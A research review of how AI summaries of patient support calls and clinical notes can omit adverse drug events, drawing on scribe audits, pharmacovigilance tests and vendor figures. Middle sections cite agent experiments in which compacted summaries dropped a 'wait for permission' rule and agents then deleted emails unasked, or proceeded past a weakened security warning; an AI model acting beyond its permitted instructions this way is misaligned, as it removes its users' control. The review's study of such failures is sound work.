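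The panel also rejected an omission if the missing fact appeared anywhere else in the note. A closer look at 40 rejected omissions suggested that ten were rejected for this reason. Some other audits count a fact as missing if it isn't in the section where it belongs. For drug safety, the right rule depends on how the record is read. A safety reviewer who reads the whole record will find a rash under "social history", but a program that searches only the "symptoms" field will not.

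Differences in how reviewers looked for omissions probably matter too. Anderson and colleagues' graders started with a list of what each note should contain, which is a good way to find omissions. Biro and colleagues' residents started with the finished draft, where omissions are harder to see than wrong statements.

Still, reviewing doesn't explain the whole spread. In the experiment, the share of errors that were omissions ranged only from 22% to 34%, but the two products in Biro and colleagues' study differed by 29 percentage points under the same reviewers. Some products therefore seem to fail mainly by leaving things out, while others make a wider range of mistakes.

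The type of document may also matter. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations and one omission in AI drafts of discharge summaries at a Japanese hospital. Omissions would then make up 5% of the errors, although the one omission, from the section on the patient's other illnesses, counted as major.

### Do people leave out less?

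An AI's omission rate is hard to judge without the rate for the people whose notes it replaces. Medical studies that compare AI with people have conflicting results, and most use ratings rather than counts of missing facts.

Some of the ratings favour AI. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, evaluated the scribe made by Suki AI, the company behind the study. Specialists listened to recordings of 97 real visits and wrote their own notes, and other clinicians rated both without knowing which was which. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness, at 4.22 out of 5 against 3.80, and the raters preferred them overall by 47% to 39%. But the raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. The AI notes date from October 2024, and Palm and colleagues describe the results as somewhat outdated.

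*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports the same pattern in a smaller trial with outpatients. Across 18 pairs of notes, the AI notes scored 4.56 for thoroughness, compared with 3.94 for the clinicians' notes, but the AI notes scored slightly lower for accuracy. The clinicians wrote their notes in ordinary practice, so they are a better stand-in for a support agent's hurried summary than the specialists' notes in the Suki study.

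Other comparisons favour people. Reddy and colleagues (2026), whose work Fox and colleagues summarize, gave five standardized primary care cases to eleven scribe products and 18 human note-takers. Thirty raters who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each note scored the human notes higher on every aspect of quality. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, an older study, also found that doctors' notes scored higher, slightly for completeness (4.16 against 4.00) and by more for patient safety (4.50 against 4.06). *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison of AI with human scribes across 710 emergency visits, in which note quality was similar for adults but the AI did worse with children.

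Most of these thoroughness and quality scores come from versions of one questionnaire, the PDQI-9, whose reliability has varied. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which two ratings of the same emergency notes had a correlation of just 0.07, while Palm and colleagues' raters agreed much more closely. Even when raters agree, they can reasonably give a long, detailed note a high thoroughness score without noticing that it lacks one remark about a fall.

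Asgari and colleagues counted omissions in both AI-written and clinician-written notes. They report that their best prompts produced "sub-human clinical error rates", but the human figure in that comparison, four omissions per note, comes from an earlier study with different reviewers. When they had clinicians write notes from the transcripts and put these through their own review, the clinicians omitted less than the AI and hallucinated slightly more. This direct comparison is better evidence, although it is small and tested an old AI model.

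*Ambient scribe in general practice* comes closest to what a drug-safety team would want to know. The AI notes were longer than the doctors' own in most sections but recorded fewer symptoms. This was partly because doctors hadn't described their physical examinations aloud in enough detail, but the notes still had fewer symptoms after doctors added the missing findings by hand. Patients usually describe adverse events as symptoms, so a longer summary may still leave out drug-safety information.

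### No study counted adverse events

None of these studies reports both how many suspected drug reactions patients mentioned and how many of those reached the notes, so none gives a miss rate for adverse events. The overall omission rates can't be used instead, because the 1,426 omissions that Asgari and colleagues called minor could include mild side effects that needed no action but that a drug company would still have to record.

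The test sets are probably too small to establish a miss rate, even if someone went back and counted the omissions. If one in ten of the 142 consultations in the 2026 study mentioned a side effect, there would be only about 14 to check, and showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300.

Consultations also differ from support calls in ways that could make the omission rate for support calls higher or lower. A patient usually sees a doctor because of a symptom, and the doctor asks about it, so it is central to the conversation and the AI is less likely to leave it out. On a refill call, the patient may mention a symptom only briefly while confirming the address and delivery date. But many support calls are shorter and simpler than consultations, so the AI has less to condense.

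The nearest medical equivalent is *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, a study of 31 telephone calls in which doctors arranged to transfer heart attack patients between hospitals. Raters noticed that the AI summaries left out some test results, medical history and examination findings that the receiving team could have used. They also often praised the summaries for leaving out parts of the conversation the team didn't need. But both callers were doctors discussing an emergency, so they had good reason to state the important facts clearly.

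## Which safety details are most likely to be lost, and why?

Summaries are most likely to lose details that a caller mentions in passing, in everyday words, with terms like "maybe" or "since". Researchers have measured several causes of such losses, but mostly in other settings, such as AI agents that write software, written hospital records and readings from home sensors. No published experiment appears to test these causes separately on support calls, so their effect there is plausible but unproven.

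### Asides

The reason for a call usually determines what goes into the summary, so the summary of the invented refill call included the parcel but not the dizziness.

The closest measured equivalent comes from AI agents. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's history approaches that limit, software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from there. Developers call this compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, planted standing instructions, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm", in long conversations about other things. Like a remark about dizziness on a refill call, such an instruction can disappear without changing the main task. The summaries kept 17% of the instructions on average, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in one test and 6.7% in another.

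In a separate experiment, an agent was told to suggest emails to delete but wait for permission before deleting any. It waited in all 100 sessions until the conversation was compacted into a summary. Afterwards, it deleted emails without waiting in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

Summaries kept real users' instructions more often. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 sessions in which people wrote software with an AI agent. The summaries dropped 19% of the users' 269 requirements overall. They dropped only 6.2% of the requirements describing what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

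These instructions weren't hard to recognise. When Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and list any standing instructions, it found 90% to 95% of them, while ordinary summaries in the same comparison kept between 1% and 12%. Telling the summariser to look for instructions helped less, and it still kept fewer than 40% in the hardest conversations. So adding a line about side effects to the prompt may not be enough, although stricter prompt rules did help in Asgari and colleagues' study of consultation notes.

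Emphasising instructions by adding "This is an important constraint" also raised the share kept from 9.1% to 22.0% with one summarising prompt and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another. But callers often play down their symptoms, as the woman on the refill call did when she said she was all right.

### Everyday words

Patients rarely use the terms in a medicine's labelling. A caller who reports feeling "fuzzy since the new tablets" could mean blurred vision, drowsiness or confusion. A model may leave out the remark as small talk, or replace it with one medical term and lose the other possibilities.

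For *GASCADE*, a pharmacovigilance study, Jamil, Dabad and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 posts from cancer forums and had models summarise the adverse events that patients reported for each drug. Medical experts judged that the models omitted 15% to 35% of the essential facts, depending on the model, while human-written summaries omitted 9%. In a separate test, all four models scored worst on mild events, although that test measured word overlap, which is a poor measure of omissions.

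The study didn't include the same posts rewritten in medical language, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the patients' wording. It may also understate the problem, because the researchers found posts by keyword search, which misses patients who only say they feel fuzzy.

### Hedges and times

Someone who says "I think it might be the new tablets" is expressing both a suspicion about the medicine and some doubt. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested whether three language models preserve this kind of doubt when they summarise written clinical documents for other clinicians. Across 1,200 documents, including discharge summaries and radiology reports, the summaries included only 50% to 55% of the findings that the researchers had marked. Of those, 43% to 46% kept their original level of certainty, and 38% to 42% became definite statements, so "possible pneumonia"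 might become "pneumonia".

Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements raised the share of those statements that kept the right level of certainty to between 56% and 63%. When the researchers asked one of the models directly how certain a statement was, it answered correctly 78% of the time, so it could often identify doubts that its summaries left out. These figures are approximate because software marked the findings, and reviewers judged its work 82% accurate.

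If a patient on a support call says a problem is "maybe the tablets", a summary that says "caused by the tablets" would overstate the patient's suspicion but still link the problem to the medicine. Leaving the phrase out could be more harmful, because the company may then see no reason to suspect the medicine and not report the case.

Timing matters for the same reason. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) compared transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos with AI summaries of them. Words about time fell slightly, from 3.6% of the text in the transcripts to 3.3% in the summaries. The summaries also had fewer conversational hedges, such as "might" and "I feel that", and a higher density of technical terms.

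A second model then judged whether each video was misleading. It missed 1 of the 64 misleading videos when it read the full transcripts and 32 when it read the summaries. With the full transcripts, it also wrongly flagged six of the ten videos that were not misleading. The summariser was a small, old model, so a current one would probably do better. But the result shows that a summary can be readable and still lack information a later reviewer needs.

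### Templates and false reassurance

A call record with fields only for the request, the action and the delivery date has no field for a patient's fall in the kitchen. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested a similar problem with invented office tasks. One AI agent correctly spotted an obstacle, such as a missing security approval, and another wrote the handover note for the agent that would act. After several rounds of compression, the warning in the note was missing or too weak to stop the action in 97.2% of cases. That figure fell to 27.8% when the compression preserved set fields for the warning. The two procedures may have differed in other ways, so the fields may not explain the whole gap.

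Some of the weakened notes still mentioned the approval but called it a formality. A call summary could similarly play down an adverse event by recording that the patient "felt a little dizzy but is fine".

A template field can be filled in incorrectly. Fox and colleagues found AI notes that recorded a physical examination for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician had said they couldn't examine the patient, but the note described a rash under the examination heading. An examination section in the template is a plausible cause. Similarly, a "side effects" field might lead a model to write "none reported" when nobody had asked about them.

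The clearest example of false reassurance comes from sensor data, not speech. In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (March 2026), Shukla, Yuan and colleagues had AI models write daily summaries of data from monitoring equipment in the homes of people with dementia. One summary read "Blood pressure remained within normal limits" for a day when the patient's systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) was 177 mmHg. The researchers counted anything above 140 as abnormally high.

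The data covered 56 people, and the researchers tested the models on 100 records, each containing one person's readings for one day. They used fixed rules to identify abnormal heart rates, blood pressures and temperatures, then checked how many of these each set of summaries reported.

| What the model received | Share of abnormalities reported |
|---|---|
| Raw readings as text (four models) | 0% to 2.1% |
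| Averages, ranges and markers of abnormal values (the same four models) | 18.8% to 36.7% |
| Charts of the readings (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 45.7% |

The near-zero figures are partly a result of how the test was designed. The prompt for the raw readings didn't give the limits, so a model had no basis for identifying a heart rate of 91 as high. The scoring also required the summary to name the measurement and explicitly call it abnormal. But even the models that received markers of abnormal values left out most of the abnormalities. One model's summaries of the raw readings scored 4 out of 5 for clarity while reporting none of the abnormalities.

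Another summary did report high blood pressure but gave a peak of 150 between 13:00 and 13:30. The real peak was 188 at 14:36, and high readings continued until nearly 18:00. Summarizing long lists of numbers differs from summarizing a conversation, so these error rates don't apply to calls. But a call summary could easily make the same two kinds of error, by wrongly saying a symptom was absent or by giving the wrong date for it.

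### Long conversations and bad transcripts

Summaries of longer conversations leave out more. In one of Wang and colleagues' sets of conversations, summaries kept about 90% of the planted instructions when the text was 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the share fell as the text grew to 100,000. The summaries stayed roughly the same length, so they also had to leave out a larger share of the text. A ten-minute support call has perhaps 2,000 tokens, far fewer than the shortest conversations in the test, so length is more likely to matter when an agent summarises a patient's whole history of calls and messages.

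An instruction's position had a less consistent effect. Most of the models were more likely to keep an instruction near the end of the conversation, probably because the request to summarise came straight after it, but this didn't hold in conversations where the agent used many tools. Repeating an instruction also helped. *You don't need long context* (2026), a study of how to compress an agent's work history, reports that ordinary summaries tend to overemphasise repeated material. On a refill call, the delivery may come up five or six times and the dizziness once, so a summary may be more likely to leave out the dizziness.

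Speech-recognition errors may remove some details before the summary is written. If the software transcribes "I've been a bit dizzy since the doctor put the dose up" with "busy" instead of "dizzy", even a perfect summary of the transcript won't mention dizziness. Reviewers would have to listen to the recording to find the omission, because comparing the summary with the transcript won't reveal it. This cause is plausible, but there is little direct evidence of how many adverse events it affects. Wake and colleagues had to correct wrongly transcribed characters before starting their experiment, and they didn't measure how the errors would have affected the summaries.

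### Summaries of summaries

A support call may be summarized more than once. One agent writes the call record, another condenses it for the customer's file, and a third may read only the file. If each agent works from the previous summary, later agents won't see any detail that an earlier one left out.

Salle and colleagues measured this in agents that had to rebuild existing computer programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt called for any constraints that should persist. The number of missing rules also varied widely by model, averaging 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

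Specific facts may be especially likely to be lost. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that compression keeps the general pattern and discards exact numbers and exceptions first. In a safety report, these would include the dose, the date and a symptom that doesn't fit the pattern.

A November experiment separates the effect of repeated summarising from that of summarising once. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of up to 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, and for most of them the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had after four rounds.

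The notes' short length explained only part of the loss. When each writer could consult the full record of earlier rounds, notes of the same length recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, in the games where they had lost most. Changing the writer's instructions made little difference. A correct fact in one note was still correct in the next 87% to 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only about 15% of the time. An agent in the games could rediscover a missing fact by playing, but an agent that has only a call summary has no way to recover it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also found that AI reviewers are poor at noticing omissions.

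In *Handoff Debt* (2026), AI agents took over unfinished programming tasks, and free-form summaries of the earlier work often preserved enough for the next agent to continue. The summaries did harm when they left out crucial evidence or when the next agent trusted them too much. Unlike someone taking over a programming task, who can rerun the tests, a safety reviewer may have only the summary.

Small losses add up along a chain. Suppose, with invented figures, that speech recognition keeps 97% of adverse events, the call summary keeps 95% of those that reach it, and a second summary for the customer's file keeps 95% of the rest. The share that survives all three stages is

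0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.875

Out of 1,000 adverse events, about 125 disappear, although no single stage loses more than 5%.

Multiplying the rates from a company's separate tests of each stage assumes that the losses are independent, meaning that an event's chance of surviving one stage doesn't depend on its chance at the others. That is unlikely to be exactly true. If every stage misses the same mumbled, offhand remarks, the losses overlap and as many as 95% of events could survive. But an early stage might keep the dizziness and drop the dose increase that made it look important. Later stages would then be more likely to drop the dizziness too, and the share of events that survives could fall below 87.5%.

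The assumption that each summary loses the same share of the remaining rules can be far off. In the programming experiment, the first summary lost 31% of the rules, and the tenth still contained about one of the three. If every summary had lost 31% of what remained, the tenth would have contained almost none. The average probably combines models that lose nearly everything at once with models that lose little.

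### Random and systematic losses

If summaries dropped one adverse event in eight at random, analysts would have fewer reports of each reaction, but the proportions would stay about the same. A drug that caused unusually many rashes would still stand out. The danger is greater when summaries mainly omit one kind of event, or events from one group of patients.

Some evidence suggests that AI errors follow patterns. Du and colleagues found that when models changed a finding's certainty, they almost always made it more certain. Only about 2% of the findings the models kept became more doubtful. Fox and colleagues found that the errors they verified in consultation notes, which included inventions as well as omissions, clustered in medication and allergy information.

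Dialect and language could have a similar effect. If speech recognition handles a regional accent badly, or a model recognizes fewer everyday words for symptoms in Polish than in English, summaries will repeatedly omit details from the same groups of callers. None of the experiments described here compared omission rates between such groups. Using one model for every call could strengthen the pattern, because the same weaknesses would affect every summary, whereas support agents have different habits and don't all overlook the same things.

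Unfamiliar reactions are perhaps the most worrying details to lose. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that learns what matters from the sentences clinicians chose to include in past hospital summaries. It works well for its purpose. In 25 hospital stays, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per AI summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed as meaningful. But a model that learns importance from past practice may give a low score to a symptom that nobody has yet connected with the drug. Liu similarly explains that agents in the games left out observations because they didn't yet know that these mattered. The importance of a new harm may become clear only when several reports are compared.

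Suppose one caller a month mentions a new reaction, and analysts start to investigate after three reports. If the summaries include every mention, the investigation starts after about three months. If they omit 12.5% of mentions at random, it starts after about three and a half months. If they omit 90% of the mentions of this particular reaction, it starts after about two and a half years, while the programme's overall omission rate hardly changes.

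## What do tests on pharmacovigilance material show?

Language models are good at finding adverse events in a text when asked to. In a GSK test from August 2026, a model recognised all 25 article abstracts that contained an adverse event, and in a hospital study AI found about 95% of adverse events. There is much less evidence on whether models keep adverse events when summarising. The published tests used material such as scientific articles, case reports and forum posts, and none appears to have used recorded patient calls. Vendors have screened hundreds of thousands of patient conversations but have published little that would let outsiders work out how many events their software missed.

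### Detection, extraction and summarising

Research on AI and adverse events covers three tasks that are easy to confuse. On the invented refill call, they would look like this:

| Task | Question for the AI | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does the call contain an adverse event? | Yes |
| Extraction | What happened, to whom, when and with which medicine? | Dizziness and a fall after a dose increase, in a woman of 71 taking a blood-pressure medicine |
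| Summarising | What does the next reader need to know? | A short record that includes the delivery, the dizziness, the fall and the dose increase |

Detection is the easiest task, because a model that identifies either the dizziness or the fall gets the right answer. Extraction requires finding both, plus the dose increase. The prompts for both tasks direct the model to the adverse event. A request for a summary usually doesn't, and the model also has to leave out most of the conversation. In the experiments with standing instructions, models that could list nearly all the instructions when asked still dropped most of them from ordinary summaries.

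Good detection of safety events therefore doesn't show that the same vendor's summaries are complete. Authenticx, for example, lists summaries and safety-event detection as separate product features.

### GSK's test on scientific articles

Drug companies also have to search the scientific literature for reports of harm, and specialists still do most of this reading by hand. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues, all at GSK, tested whether AI could do some of it. They gave an unnamed commercial model the abstracts and full texts of 89 publications that a specialist had already assessed.

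The team used three prompts to detect reportable adverse events, pregnancy information and potential safety signals. They used two more to request summaries of the abstract and the full article that included all safety-relevant information. The model made no detection errors, and the team judged 94% of the full-text summaries correct.

The samples were small, so the true failure rates could be much higher than these results suggest. For the 25 abstracts with an adverse event, the one-sided 95% bound on the miss rate is

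p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%

The same method gives the other bounds:

| Task | Correct | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an adverse event | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| Detecting pregnancy information | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Detecting a potential safety signal | 29 of 29 | 10% |
| Summarising an abstract | 89 of 89 | 3% |
| Summarising a full article | 84 of 89 | 11% |

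The model also raised no false alarms on the 64 abstracts without an adverse event, but a sample this small can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. That rate would create a lot of unnecessary work in a large collection where few articles describe an event.

All five failed summaries involved complex tables that the software couldn't convert properly into text, so the information was damaged before the model summarised it. The same would happen if speech recognition turned "dizzy" into "busy". The team didn't process images, so the test doesn't cover events that appear only in figures.

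Articles are also easier to summarise than calls, because an abstract about a drug reaction is usually written to tell readers about that reaction, in medical terms. The summarising prompts asked for all the safety information, whereas the prompt for a support-call summary may ask only for the reason for the call and the outcome. Glaser and colleagues reviewed the output themselves and don't say whether they refined the prompts on the same 89 publications.

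The model took 30 minutes to process the whole batch, while a person would have needed an estimated 890. Glaser and colleagues suggest that companies could eventually stop having people review every article. A miss rate of up to 11% would be hard to accept without that review, so the change would first require a much larger test.

### AI summaries of case reports

*Summarizing FAERS Narratives with Generative AI*, a 2024 poster by the FDA and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, tested summarising more directly. FAERS is the FDA's database of adverse event reports, and it received more than 20 million cases in a decade. The poster examined whether AI could condense the reports' narratives for the agency's safety reviewers.

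They tried two methods. The first was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on material like that in the intended task. They had Long T5, a Google model, fill in hidden passages in about a million FAERS narratives, then trained it to summarise using medical articles and literature reviews, because they had few summaries of actual FAERS cases. For the second method, which needed no training, they gave three small ready-made models a prompt containing one case and a good human-written summary of it.

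For comparison, they had 26 summaries that FDA reviewers had written, all from reviews of allergic reactions. They judged the AI summaries in four ways:

- They measured how closely the wording and meaning matched the human summaries.
- They checked whether the probabilities a model assigned to its own words revealed when it was guessing.
- They used another program to list the drugs, symptoms and outcomes in each narrative and its summary, and compared the lists.
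- They read the summaries themselves.

The fine-tuned model had the best average similarity scores. About 78% of its wording matched the human summaries, but it reproduced only about 25% of the reviewers' wording. Presumably, it paraphrased some of the rest. The word probabilities did not help, even with an answer that one model had entirely invented when given an incomplete prompt. The program that listed drugs and symptoms also missed some key events and outcomes. When the team read the summaries, they found that all the models could omit or misrepresent important parts of a case.

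In one example, a 60-year-old man developed a rash and felt his throat close 30 minutes after an injection of tirzepatide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, and went to the emergency department. The AI summary, written by a small model called Gemma 2B, reported the visit as a hospital admission, which would make the event serious under the reporting rules. It also stated that the reaction followed his first dose, which was a guess.

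The same summary left out that he had stopped taking the drug, which the human summary included. Assessors want to know this because recovery after stopping a medicine is a reason to suspect the medicine. Yet the AI summary scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity of meaning to the human one. Neither summary gave the 2.5 mg dose.

These models were small even by 2024 standards, and a current one would very likely do better. The scores would still be a problem, because a summary can closely resemble a good one and still get the facts about the hospital and the treatment wrong.

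Drug dates were also a problem in a later test, reported in *Leveraging Generative AI for Efficient Patient Safety Narrative Drafting*. A model drafted safety narratives from 30 published case reports about semaglutide, another diabetes and weight-loss drug. The drafts averaged 7.5 out of 10. The lowest scores included 6.4 for how clearly the drafts gave the treatment dates or group, and 7 for the completeness of basic patient details. These ratings don't show how many drafts lacked a date.

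The only measured omission rates for adverse event summaries appear to come from the 2025 cancer-forum study by Jamil and colleagues. The AI summaries in that study left out 15% to 35% of essential facts. The system extracted each drug, event and severity from the posts, then summarised that list. Removing the extraction step lowered the summaries' word-overlap scores by 32% to 70%, depending on the model.

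In Asgari and colleagues' consultation study, by contrast, listing the facts first nearly doubled the major omissions. The results may differ because Jamil and colleagues' first step looked specifically for adverse events, so other matters couldn't fill the list. The two studies also used different models and measures. Each forum summary combined what many patients had written about one drug, which may be useful to a doctor but can't replace a record of what happened to each patient.

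### How reliably does AI detect adverse events?

Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026) give the broadest view of detection and extraction in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review from August. They found 83 studies published between January 2022 and March 2026. The largest group, 26 studies, used hospital notes and similar records. Ten used social media and other patient-written text, and four concerned searches of the literature or safety documents. The review does not list recorded support calls as a data source.

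The studies differed too much in task and method for Kim and colleagues to combine their results into one recall figure. In one study of hospital records, recall ranged from 87.5% to 100%. Further examples appear in two reviews, *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (Zitu, Manne and colleagues, 2025) and *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025).

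| What the AI looked for | Material | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clots in the lungs acquired in hospital | Hospital records | 87.5% to 100% | 1.1% to 5.1% |
| Immune reactions to cancer drugs | Records from three groups of patients | 74% to 88% | 6% to 15% |
| Adverse events in cancer care | Hospital encounters | About 95% | About 6% |
| Nerve damage from taxanes, a group of cancer drugs | Clinical text, within 30 days | About 61% | Not reported in the review |

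The differences don't show which system is better, because some events are much easier to recognise than others. A scan report may name a blood clot outright, while a patient may describe nerve damage as tingling or numbness. Counting by patient instead of by note also raises recall, since the system then has to find only one of several mentions of an event.

The third row is a real example of rare events causing low precision. Only about 15% of the flagged encounters contained an event, which implies that about 1.1% of all encounters did. In 10,000 encounters, people would have to check nearly 700 flagged ones, but the AI would miss only about five of 110 events. Zitu and colleagues therefore recommend using such systems for a first sort, with pharmacists making the final decision.

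Support calls could well have a similarly low share of adverse events, but AI might not reach 95% recall on them, because clinicians write hospital notes partly to record what is wrong with the patient. *Adverse Event Signal Detection Using Patients' Concerns in Pharmaceutical Care Records* (Nishioka, Watabe and colleagues, 2024) tested AI on text closer to patients' own words, the concerns noted in pharmacists' records. But those records may contain only the remarks that a pharmacist thought worth writing down.

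Extraction is harder than detection. In an early example, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-3.5, called AE-GPT, to extract symptoms, tests, treatments and times from reports about flu vaccines. They trained it on 72 reports and tested it on 19. Its F1 score was 0.704 when an extracted phrase had to match the human annotation exactly and 0.816 when a partial match was enough.

Models have also extracted medicine names more accurately than adverse events. Zitu and colleagues describe a comparison across hospital records, medical literature and social media in which GPT-4 had an F1 score of about 92% for medicine names but only 52% to 69% for adverse events. On a refill call, the medicine would probably be in the record anyway, and the adverse event is what makes the call a safety case.

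Newer models have probably improved on many of these figures, but weak study design is a separate problem. Two reviewers independently rated the evaluation design in Kim and colleagues' 83 studies. One found a high risk of bias in 58 studies and the other in 63. Many of the studies reported a single score without a confidence interval, and few repeated their tests at other institutions. The high scores from well-prepared test sets therefore probably overstate how well the systems would work in everyday use.

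### What vendors report about patient conversations

Vendors have access to the conversations that the research lacks. Their case studies are useful evidence that companies use AI screening on a large scale, but the vendors chose which results to publish.

Authenticx's *How Supervised AI Reduced Manual Review by 90% in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) describes a drug maker that had to monitor every patient interaction with its chatbots and voicebots for adverse events and couldn't keep up by hand. The vendor's software took over the first check and achieved "99% accuracy" on more than 372,000 interactions.

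At 99% accuracy, the software would have classified about 3,720 of those interactions wrongly. If 3% of them contained an event, there would be about 11,160 events, and the software could have missed a third of them if all its errors were misses. The real result is presumably much better, since the software did flag events and people checked some of its decisions, including possible misses. But Authenticx doesn't report how many events the interactions contained, how many the software found or who decided the correct answers. The missing recall figure is more important because the client eventually stopped manual review.

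The case study also reports that human agents mislabelled safety events "nearly 40% of the time", mostly through false alarms rather than missed events. The vendor doesn't give the numbers behind the percentage, so it is unclear what it is a percentage of. If nearly 40% of the interactions the agents flagged contained no event, more than 60% of their alarms were real, compared with 15% for the AI in the hospital study. That would be a good result for people trained to flag anything doubtful. If they got nearly 40% of all the interactions they reviewed wrong, they did much worse.

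The published accounts also differ on how much work the system saved. The March case study reports the equivalent of about 20 full-time employees, while Authenticx's *Built for High Stakes*, from September, reports about 40 for what appears to be the same project. The system may have expanded in between, but the September article doesn't explain the change.

In a case study of a top-ten drug company's support programme, IQVIA counted 2,738 reportable safety events, about 3% of the records reviewed. Of these, 2,234 came from audio. Agents had not reported 459 events. If those are among the 2,738, the agents missed about 17% of the events that the whole process found. Their true miss rate would be higher if both the agents and the software missed others.

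The case study doesn't include the number of events that agents reported but the software missed. IQVIA presumably has the data to calculate it. This would give a useful first estimate of the software's recall, though the estimate would be too high because agents are more likely to report obvious events, which are also easier for software to find.

In another project, IQVIA found 8,331 events that call-centre agents had never reported, along with 8,510 follow-ups containing significant updates. Numbers this large are a good reason to check people's work with software, but they don't give a miss rate without the number of calls or of events that agents did report.

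IQVIA's *Streamlining Audio Data for Adverse Event Detection* (2025) also uses the figure 99%, but for transcription accuracy. If that means 99% of words are correct, the transcript of a 1,500-word call would still have about 15 wrong words, which might all be harmless or might include the name of a symptom.

The strongest claim, "zero missed events", appears in material accompanying IQVIA's *Multichannel Pharmacovigilance*, an infographic with figures from 2022. It refers to 60,000 calls a year. With the software, 1.3 full-time employees could monitor these calls instead of 22. IQVIA later described them as calls between a bot and insurance companies, with no patients on the line, so adverse events may have been rare. IQVIA doesn't say how many adverse events there were or how it established that the software had missed none.

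A second project in the same material has better evidence. European inspectors found that a drug company had overlooked adverse events from a support programme, and the company had 30 days to search its suppliers' records. The software went through 1.5 million pages and found 5,939 previously undetected events. An outside firm then carried out three manual audits, which were the right kind of check because they looked for events the software had missed. They found none, but IQVIA doesn't report how many events were in the audited records. If there were 30, the software could still have missed about 10% of events.

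All these vendor figures are for software that searches conversations for safety events. None measures how often a summary of the same conversation leaves the event out. Authenticx announced in September that its newer product also fills in safety forms from the conversation for people to check, but the announcement gives no error rate for the forms.

### The missing end-to-end study

No published study appears to have followed adverse events from recorded patient conversations through an AI summary to a filed report, so nobody knows what share of the events patients mention to a company are lost because of its summaries.

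*AskGLP1* (2026) compared 137,784 Reddit posts about side effects of GLP-1 drugs, the group that includes semaglutide, with 295,786 FAERS reports. The two sources' rankings of side effects had a correlation of only 0.21, and everyday side effects were more prominent on Reddit. This remained true when the study used only FAERS reports from consumers. Some of the difference could come from events lost on the way to the regulator, but people may also post about different problems from those they report. Comparing overall numbers can't separate these explanations, because that requires tracking individual events.

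A study that did this would need to start with the recordings. Two trained safety reviewers would independently listen to each call and list every adverse event and special situation, with details such as doses and dates, before seeing the summary. Starting from the transcripts would be cheaper but would miss anything speech recognition had lost. The summaries would have to come from the system and prompt the company normally uses, because a prompt asking for safety information would test a different task.

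The researchers would then look for each event in the transcript, the summary, the triage decision and the final case report. They would also have to separate lost events from those a qualified person saw and correctly decided not to report. Otherwise, a company that assessed its cases carefully would appear to be losing events. Comparing the AI summaries with human agents' notes on the same calls would show which left out more events.

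The study would be large but feasible. A random sample of 10,000 calls would contain roughly 300 reportable events at IQVIA's rate of about 3%, enough to show a miss rate below 1% if the summaries included all of them. One reviewer would need about 1,670 hours to listen to the calls at ten minutes each, or roughly a year of full-time work, and a second reviewer would double the total hours. The largest source in IQVIA's case study, apparently the audio recordings, supplied 44,655 records in six months, so one large support programme could provide the sample in about six weeks.

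Getting access to the recordings may be harder than the work itself. Drug companies and their contractors hold the recordings, which contain private health information. A company that took part would also have to process any unreported adverse events the reviewers found, and some of those might already be past their reporting deadline.

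## Can another AI model detect what a summary left out?

Another AI model can detect only some of what a summary left out. The usual automated check uses an LLM judge, a large language model that compares a summary with its source and reports errors. In the most detailed test so far, from August 2026, judges were good at noticing statements that the researchers had added or changed, but they detected omissions little better than chance. Having a model list the facts in a conversation and then look for each one in the summary worked better, but the best version flagged only 36.9% of the notes that had an omission. None of the tests used calls to drug companies.

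### Building notes with a known gap

The Composo team that audited three AI scribes also ran the August test, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. To measure whether a judge notices omissions, the researchers needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. Public collections pair consultations with clinicians' notes, which many studies treat as the correct answer. The team first checked 98 of these notes against the transcripts.

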